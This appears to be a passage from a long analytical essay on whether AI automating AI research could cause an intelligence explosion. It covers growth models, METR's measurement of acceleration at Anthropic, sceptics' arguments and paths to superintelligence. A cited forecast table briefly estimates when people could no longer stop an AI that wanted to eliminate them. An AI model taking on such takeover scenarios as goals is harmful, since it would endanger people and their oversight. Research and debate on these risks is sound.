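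Other evidence bears on whether experiments have to be large. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. That supports the version with complements. But researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation methods are plausible. If AI researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many on the same chips. More efficient software would not help in the same way, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion.

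A bottleneck may also allow a large acceleration before it stops the loop. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers a σ of about 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A decade's progress would then take about four months, though this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense.

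### Efficiency and capability

Most versions of the growth model start from full automation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli instead considers AI that gradually takes over research while some tasks still need people. He separates two kinds of progress that A combines: capability, the share α of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

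Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. The model makes the human limit exact. With L human researchers, and σ now measuring how well some research tasks can substitute for others, research capacity cannot exceed

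L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

however cheap AI becomes. At Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, AI that can do 90% of the tasks could raise research capacity to at most about 370 times what the people could achieve alone. If no task could make up for another (σ = 0), the limit would be ten times.

An explosion requires both kinds of progress to keep ahead of the growing difficulty of research:

λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1.

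Here η measures how quickly efficiency rises as AI technology advances, and μ measures how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency side at 1.07, using the falling cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance and the growth in research staff. For the capability side, he combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's test set. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. He attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to software, and estimates the capability side at 3.45.

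Both central estimates pass the test, but the efficiency estimate only just does. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. That figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A penalty as large as Ho and Whitfill's would push the efficiency figure far below 1. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so better data on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run would reduce the uncertainty most.

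### Stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI will probably help more with some parts of AI research than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short burst of growth. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

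A task that is hard to automate need not stop the loop if automation keeps reaching new tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work that reaches this conclusion for a loop that includes both software and hardware. But they know of no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

The loop could also speed up only in a narrow area. Automated researchers can test a faster algorithm within hours, but progress in biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments on living things. Cunningham and colleagues consider rapid acceleration more likely in tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, than across all useful abilities. This might produce AI systems that are extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics but not superintelligent, at least until they found better methods of learning everything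 else.

Training time is a separate constraint, because a large run can take three months or more and adding researchers does not shorten it. By the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, efficiency doubles about every two weeks, so a model that took three months to train would be about six doublings out of date when it was finished. Companies could respond by using shorter runs or by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that more efficient algorithms could themselves shorten training runs and experiments. Nobody has yet shown how much these workarounds would help.

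Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones, however many researchers are available. The Jones model omits this limit, so in the model an infinite number of researchers would produce infinite progress instantly. Economists have mostly checked it against growth of a few percent a year, so its forecasts are least reliable for the extreme speeds that make an explosion alarming.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

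Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improvement would then carry it several orders of magnitude further at an accelerating pace. He first argues that this claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. It is fair to ask this of anyone confident of an explosion. But acceleration is not extraordinary in the growth model, where it happens whenever r is above 1, and estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The evidence supports neither confidence in an explosion nor the very low credence that Thorstad recommends. There is much less evidence that r would *stay* above 1 through a millionfold improvement, which is closer to the claim he attacks.

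Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 to less than one. The growth model already includes this effect as β, and a positive β does not by itself make the loop fade. In computer chips, one of Thorstad's own examples, output grew far faster than research effort even though ideas became much harder to find. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so companies needed about 18 times as much effort to keep chip capacity doubling every two years. Effort doubled a little over four times while chip capacity doubled more than 21 times, which gives an r of about 5. The effort included equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower.

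Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Bottlenecks are the best reason to doubt an explosion, though nobody has measured how much they would limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's model gives the same limit for 90% automation when no task can make up for another. Of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the one with large experiments also supports the objection, but the other does not. Bottlenecks would also limit progress less if the share of tasks that can't be sped up kept shrinking instead of staying at a tenth.

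Thorstad's next reason is physical limits, which are certain to end any acceleration eventually. Transistors are already close to the size of atoms, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts count mainly against a loop that depends on better hardware, whereas a software loop could run on existing chips. Software efficiency must also have a limit, but it is unknown how far today's software is from it.

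Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength. But whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, but METR's time horizons are now such a measure.

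The objection is strongest against the assumption that R grows in proportion to A. Using efficiency gains to run more copies of the same system raises the number of automated researchers proportionally, but nobody knows how much more research a smarter system trained with those gains would do.

### What a fading loop would still produce

If r is below 1, progress slows but continues. Suppose AI fully automates its own research, r is 0.7, λ is 0.5, the stock of chips never grows, and software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Software then becomes a thousand times more efficient in about eight years. If r is 1.5 instead, the same gain takes a little over two years.

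Over several decades, the stock of chips would grow too. Research effort would then rise with both efficiency and computing power, and the model settles into steady growth:

growth rate of A = r / (1 − r) × growth rate of computing power.

These are continuous rates, and the formula applies when r is below 1. If computing power grew by only 30% a year, from cheaper chips alone, and r were 0.7, software efficiency would grow by about 84% a year. Starting from r = 1.2 and giving experiments two-thirds of the weight leads to about 69% a year. Both rates are well below the present pace, but either would produce a huge gain by 2100 if it lasted.

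A fading loop would therefore delay superintelligence more than prevent it, as long as more efficient software keeps producing more capable AI. That link could weaken, and Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only with enough computing power to use them, so capabilities level off whenever computing power stops growing. They also suggest that past algorithms may have worked best at large scale simply because companies expected ever more chips and looked for algorithms that would make use of them.

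## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Historical data cannot settle whether r is above or below 1. But AI systems already do much of the work inside the leading AI companies, so researchers can look for an acceleration directly. The first detailed measurements appeared in the second half of 2026. Most show faster progress, but it is much less clear how much of the gain AI caused and whether the gain will grow.

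### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure this speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

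The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Single benchmarks wear out, because a test that separates one year's models is too easy for the next year's. Epoch's index therefore places all models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Researchers find the values that best fit a large table of scores. Because some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, researchers can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

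METR gave each model the date most Anthropic employees could first use it, so unreleased models count too. It then compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9× (95% interval: 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
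| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The range in the second row is wide because capability has no natural unit. Researchers have to assume how task difficulty is spread along the scale, and assumptions that stretch the upper end make recent progress look faster. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and the lowest estimate among them shows almost no acceleration.

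According to METR, the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that the main estimate could be too high, because Anthropic may have fitted its newer models to the benchmarks and its progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

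METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean that each year AI adds as much progress as 0.72 years at the old pace, and that without AI the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said that AI had led people to try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reports that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life".

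Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. METR's overall estimate of the pace is close to the 1.9 in its published analysis, so a reader who ignores the hidden evidence would reach a similar estimate with less confidence. The 80% guess has much less public support. Outsiders also can't check the finding, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These two findings matter most for an intelligence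 explosion, and the public has to rely on METR's word for both.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the assessment appeared as the company was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. But Anthropic also had reason to understate the speed-up, because its own safety policy treats a doubled pace of progress as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same report contained an indicator that, by METR's calculation, implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

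### Code and delegated tasks

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But code is an input to research, and more code does not necessarily lead to better models. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

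Two of Anthropic's internal tests come closer to measuring useful work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the other test, each new model tries to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, the first of a family of larger models, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. AI improves fastest at this kind of task, because a computer can time a program within seconds. The result does not mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times cheaper, because engineers have presumably already removed most of their waste.

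Employees estimate larger speedups than have been measured. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, though METR gave these answers little weight. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported working a median of three times as fast, but increasing the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

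Anthropic has also classified its research tasks by how much supervision AI needs to do them. The share that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share doesn't account for how important the tasks are or how long the rest take. If the delegated tasks had once filled 26% of researchers' time and now took none of it, the same people would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

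### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The steepest acceleration is in OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that since February 2026 this loss has fallen seven times as fast as before. A language model gives a probability p to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average of −log p for the pieces that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this ability to predict is the source of a model's intelligence and that most other training methods only make use of it.

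That does not mean AI research has become seven times as fast, because loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss can therefore miss large gains. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later stages of training, which is partly why loss had been improving so slowly.

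A commenter on the forum LessWrong offers a more mundane explanation for the break. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of human ideas, and then used chips it had been unable to exploit before. Averaged over the period since 2022, the loss fell by between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the early rate and less than a third of the recent one. If gw is right, the recent decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

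The measurement may also be flawed. The test set is small, and GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which can shift the scores. Broader indices of public models also don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the gap between OpenAI's loss figures and capability measures, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. Until somebody tests this, the loss figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved rapidly, but only weak evidence of why.

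### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. Training compute has not accelerated, so software must account for the whole increase. If software used to supply half of all progress, its pace has to triple for the total to double. If it supplied two-thirds, its pace has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
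2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments has not accelerated, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold pace then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the necessary figure may be about ten.

This is surprisingly close to the 12-fold estimate from the Slack polls, but both numbers are uncertain. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the second step requires cubing instead of squaring and gives 8 to 27. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, the first two steps give less than three. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was speeding up Anthropic's staff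 even fourfold. Doubts about a tenfold gain are also a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole doubling.

### What the sceptics claim

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that this feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so, let alone to run away. He argues that large gains on benchmarks bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that merely keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources because ideas get harder to find. Some of the help from better AI therefore goes to maintaining the current pace, and he concludes that the rest is far too small to produce the next improvement.

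Naam's estimate can be written as a feedback ratio f, the amount of further progress that each unit of progress produces by improving AI. A loop sustains itself when f reaches 1, so his figure puts f at 0.1 to 0.2. One unit of progress then leads to f more, which leads to f² more, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − f). For his values the total is 1.11 to 1.25, so AI's help raises the pace of progress by 11% to 25%.

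METR's figures suggest a stronger loop than Naam estimated. If AI supplies 0.72 of a pace of 1.9, it accounts for 38% of current progress, which corresponds to an f of 0.38. With the lower acceleration of 1.4, f is 0.23. The loop would then be two and a half to four and a half times too weak to sustain itself today, compared with Naam's estimate of five to ten. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the loop has had time to settle and that METR's guess about AI's share is right. The value of f could also rise as AI takes over more of the work.

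The November findings count most against Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration, which he made in September, before METR published its data on Anthropic's unreleased models. They don't affect his argument that progress takes ever more effort, which Cotra also relies on, although she finds an explosion much more plausible than he does. Naam warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

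The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a different objection in a September 2026 note on Anthropic's chart of delegated tasks. He lists a series of steps that people tend to conflate, though none guarantees the next: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now let AI write nearly all their code and ship somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it remains unclear how much users have gained.

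He expects the same in research. AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People will still do the work between those tasks, and that work will limit how fast research moves. He also warns that researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas. Individual output could then rise while the field slows down, and nobody would notice for years, because real progress is often clear only in retrospect.

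METR's assessment is relevant to one link in this series. At Anthropic, heavy delegation to AI has coincided with faster measured progress, and METR thinks the delegation probably caused most of the speedup. However, Narayanan would expect code output to rise much more than the pace of progress, as it did here, with eight times as much code and roughly twice the pace. He would also expect METR's finding that AI cannot yet do the most important parts of model training alone. AECI covers well-specified tasks, so its results cannot resolve his worry about progress that no benchmark captures.

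Expert opinion from before the speed-up does little to support the sceptics. In a late 2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. That was only five problems out of 15, and a reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so the leap was smaller than it looks, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

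The same experts expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise by only about 40% by 2030, from $14.2 million to $20 million. They gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 three companies would each be worth at least $10 billion and have no more than five employees. These forecasts describe steady change, and it is too early to tell how accurate they are.

### An explosion or a one-time gain

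A doubling in the pace of software progress could be the first stage of an explosion or the full extent of AI's effect. In the growth model, suppose that software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, so that r is 1, and that λ is 0.5. If AI then multiplies research effort by four, the pace of software progress doubles. What happens next depends on whether AI's contribution keeps growing.

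| AI's multiplication of research effort | Pace at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4× | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Starts at 4× and triples every year | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Starts at 4× and grows tenfold every year | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

In the first row, AI gives research a permanent boost, but the faster pace uses up ideas sooner and progress drifts back towards its old rate. The models stay better than they would have been, but the gain happens only once. In the second row, AI has to improve quickly just to keep the pace doubled. Even in the third row, the pace levels off at about three times the old one. An explosion requires the growth of AI's contribution to accelerate, as it would in a fully automated loop with r above 1.

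All three rows start from the same number, so a single measurement of the pace in October 2026 cannot distinguish them. The index data are also consistent with a simpler one-time gain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped when the Mythos models arrived and otherwise rose at the old rate. A larger model can cause such a jump without any help from AI in research. The unreleased models' scores continued to climb steeply, which is evidence against a jump alone. But when dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well.

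The next year of scores should help distinguish between explanations of the speed-up. On METR's trend, AECI rises by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025. If the speed-up was a one-time jump, scores should rise by about 15 points over the coming year. If the pace has doubled permanently, they should rise by about 29, and if the process is compounding, by clearly more. Epoch AI tests for acceleration similarly, by comparing how well a straight line, a line with one break and an exponential curve fit the data. One break would be consistent with a lasting but limited gain. A second upward break, at several companies and without faster growth in compute, would be much better evidence of an explosion.

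Settling the matter from scores alone may take a while, because the difference between the first and last rows of the table after one year, 1.4 against 2.8, is about as wide as METR's present margin of error. Causal evidence could settle it sooner. For example, an AI company could randomly assign some teams to work with last year's models for a few months and compare their discoveries with those of other teams. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether AI's contribution is growing, and how fast.

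## From human-level AI to abilities far beyond people's

Faster AI research brings AGI closer, but someone can expect AGI within ten years and still doubt that anything much more capable will follow. As Genewein and colleagues define the terms in *From AGI to ASI*, an AI that matched good human experts in every field would be past AGI but well short of superintelligence.

Someone can also expect superintelligence but doubt that it would have much power. Superintelligence is defined by cognitive ability, not by control of money, factories or weapons, so in the risk equation this doubt lowers the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence and leaves P(S), the chance that superintelligence exists by 2100, unchanged. Doubts about whether AI can reach that level of ability lower P(S) instead. Sceptics often cite the same obstacle, such as slow clinical trials, for both doubts. Anyone who lowers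 both probabilities because of it may be counting it twice.

### Routes beyond the human level

A trained AI is a computer file, so its owner can copy it and everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only a few companies can now afford would become cheap even if the best models never improved.

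More computing power can also make each copy think faster. An AI that worked 50 times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about a week. But when today's models think for longer, their performance improves at first and then levels off.

Better algorithms might raise that ceiling. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, gives a theoretical reason to think there is room for them. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as evidence arrives, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it more closely as they get more computing power. However, simple approximations need explosively growing resources for each small gain. Chess engines face the same problem and solve it by examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Genewein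 and colleagues conclude that in practice, individual AI systems will need new ideas as well as more chips to keep improving.

If those ideas don't come, individual systems might stay near the human level while their number keeps growing. A group of them could still surpass its members, as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. AI groups would have some advantages over human ones. Copies can pool what each has learned, and an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers. However, human groups owe much of their success to members who know different things, and nobody knows how much a million copies of one model would gain from working together.

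Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would amount to superintelligence. This is persuasive for work that people can divide into parts and check, but less so for problems that depend on a single insight that none of the systems can have.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Progress might stall after AGI because ideas become harder to find, as they did in chip research, which now needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up its pace. Genewein and colleagues think a company could multiply its artificial researchers by the same factor within hours by taking computing power away from other jobs, or within weeks by installing more chips. It could also wait for effective compute to grow. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase takes log₁₀ 18 ≈ 1.26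 years.

They concede that the last figure is slightly too optimistic for a company with a fixed budget, because part of the tenfold growth comes from higher spending on hardware. The fourfold yearly fall in costs alone gives a wait of log 18 / log 4 ≈ 2.1 years. The chip industry, by contrast, needed its 18-fold increase over about four decades, or roughly 7% a year.

Faster progress would also use up the easy ideas sooner. If chips improved at ten times the historical pace, research effort would have to increase at least tenfold at the start and then nearly double every year. If the number of artificial researchers quadrupled every year, that would still be enough.

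However, the example covers only the thinking. Artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data, just as researchers at AI companies have to compete for chips to test their ideas. More capable systems might also cost much more to run, so the same money would pay for fewer of them. The calculation is therefore a good answer to the claim that a shortage of researchers will stop progress, but it doesn't address other possible obstacles.

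### What no mind can predict

One candidate is the unpredictability of the world. In a chaotic system, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. Suppose that an error of size δ doubles every d days, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ).

If errors double every two days, roughly as in weather forecasting, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise by about 40. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because very small errors grow faster. A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the data but can't recover information that the data don't contain. Genewein and colleagues include finite precision among the fundamental limits on a superintelligence. They write that organisms, economies and societies, like the weather,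 may be impossible to simulate precisely enough.

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make a related claim about human affairs. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation but forecasting doesn't, so a good team can already extract almost all the useful information from the available data.

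The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes the use of tools, including AI, so they were not comparing AI with unaided brains. This makes their prediction easier to defend but less reassuring, because a team that keeps up with AI by adopting its forecasts has not shown that people could do without it or tell when it was misleading them.

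Limits on prediction also apply to everyone. A chess player who sees two moves further than an opponent usually wins without foreseeing the end of the game. A system that can act repeatedly doesn't need to see far ahead either, because it can measure again and adjust. Chaos rules out a superintelligence that plans every event decades in advance, but not one that responds to events better than people do.

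### Experiments and other slow steps

An AI system that designed a perfect drug in an afternoon would still have to test whether the drug worked. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk he gave in July, Narayanan points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Chemical reactions and factory construction also take time, however fast the computers are.

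Bottlenecks like those that Thorstad described in AI research can hold back any large project. Suppose that a project takes ten years, and AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous while the other 10% keeps its old pace. The project now takes one year, so it runs ten times faster, and no further improvement in AI can make it any faster. In general, if AI eliminates the time spent on a fraction f of the work, the speed-up is

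1 / (1 − f).

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering before AI. The rest includes working out what customers need and taking responsibility for what a company releases. If AI did the coding instantly and changed nothing else, software projects would run about 1.5 times as fast. A century of technological progress could fit into one year only if the steps AI didn't speed up took no more than 1% of the original time.

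The arithmetic is sound, but f can change. Researchers who choose their experiments better need fewer of them. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI picked candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Companies can also run many trials at the same time. Some waiting times depend on money and rules as much as on biology. In 2020, companies took Covid-19 vaccines from design to authorisation in under a year, partly because governments paid for large trials and factories in advance.

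Long waits also matter less over a long period. If every advance in a field required a ten-year trial, there would still be time for seven trials in a row before 2100. Even a tenfold speed-up would compress the progress otherwise expected by 2100 into about seven and a half years. And trials exist to check that a treatment helps people without harming them, so a system or person intent on harm would skip most of them.

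Slow experiments thus limit what a superintelligence could achieve in its first years. They give no reason to doubt that it would exist, unless AI needs such experiments to become much more intelligent.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argued for that kind of dependence in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that improving the brain alone can't raise a mind's intelligence indefinitely, because intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop ordinary human abilities. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but none of them did modern science. On this view, most of a modern person's intelligence lies outside the brain, in language,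 books, tools and institutions. Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have equally exceptional achievements.

The brain clearly matters too, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't become scientists. AI also starts with much of what civilisation has produced, because it learns from most of what people have written and can use the same software and, increasingly, the same laboratories. If progress comes from civilisations more than from individual brains, a large population of AI systems that share their discoveries might work as a civilisation of its own. Chollet's essay is therefore a good argument against a program making itself superintelligent in isolation, but a much weaker one against superintelligence emerging from AI systems that operate throughout the economy.

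A more specific version of this worry is the "abstraction barrier", an idea from Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers behind *From AGI to ASI*. Current models learn from concepts that people have already worked out, such as force and cause. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. To go beyond human concepts, an AI might have to form new ones from raw observations and test them against the physical world, in which case its intelligence could grow only as fast as experiments allow.

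Nobody has run this test on a large scale, and recent achievements don't settle the question. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing framework and creating a new one. Genewein and colleagues think AI has so far mostly done the first two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be another example, since it came from a search for a way to combine two ideas. But nobody can say whether it also contains new concepts until people can follow the whole proof. Even if the barrier is real, a large group of AI systems could surpass human organisations through speed, memory and numbers, using only the concepts people already have.

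### How long the gap might last

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

| What happens after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
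| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | – |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He leaves one cell empty because he expects other changes to have made the question obsolete by then. His median time to genius-level AI is shorter than his median time to widespread use, so he thinks AI will probably surpass the best people before most offices finish adopting the human-level version.

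In the table, Alexander also gives a 25% chance that AI capable of a century's progress in a year will take more than 50 years to follow AGI. If that gap is independent of AGI's date, his figures, including a 75% chance of AGI by 2045, imply at least a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) that such AI exists by 2095. The chance would be higher if the same obstacles delay both, and counting cases where AGI arrives after 2045 but the gap is short would also raise it. Someone who thinks AGI is likely soon can still be far from certain about the most powerful forms of superintelligence.

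His main argument is that in many domains AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. He cites chess and Go, where he says it took only a few years to get from first beating a professional to beating everyone. Go took less than two years, from October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional, to May 2017, when it beat the world's top-ranked player. Poker was also quick. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes the program Polaris, which narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six. Chess took longer. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and none beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

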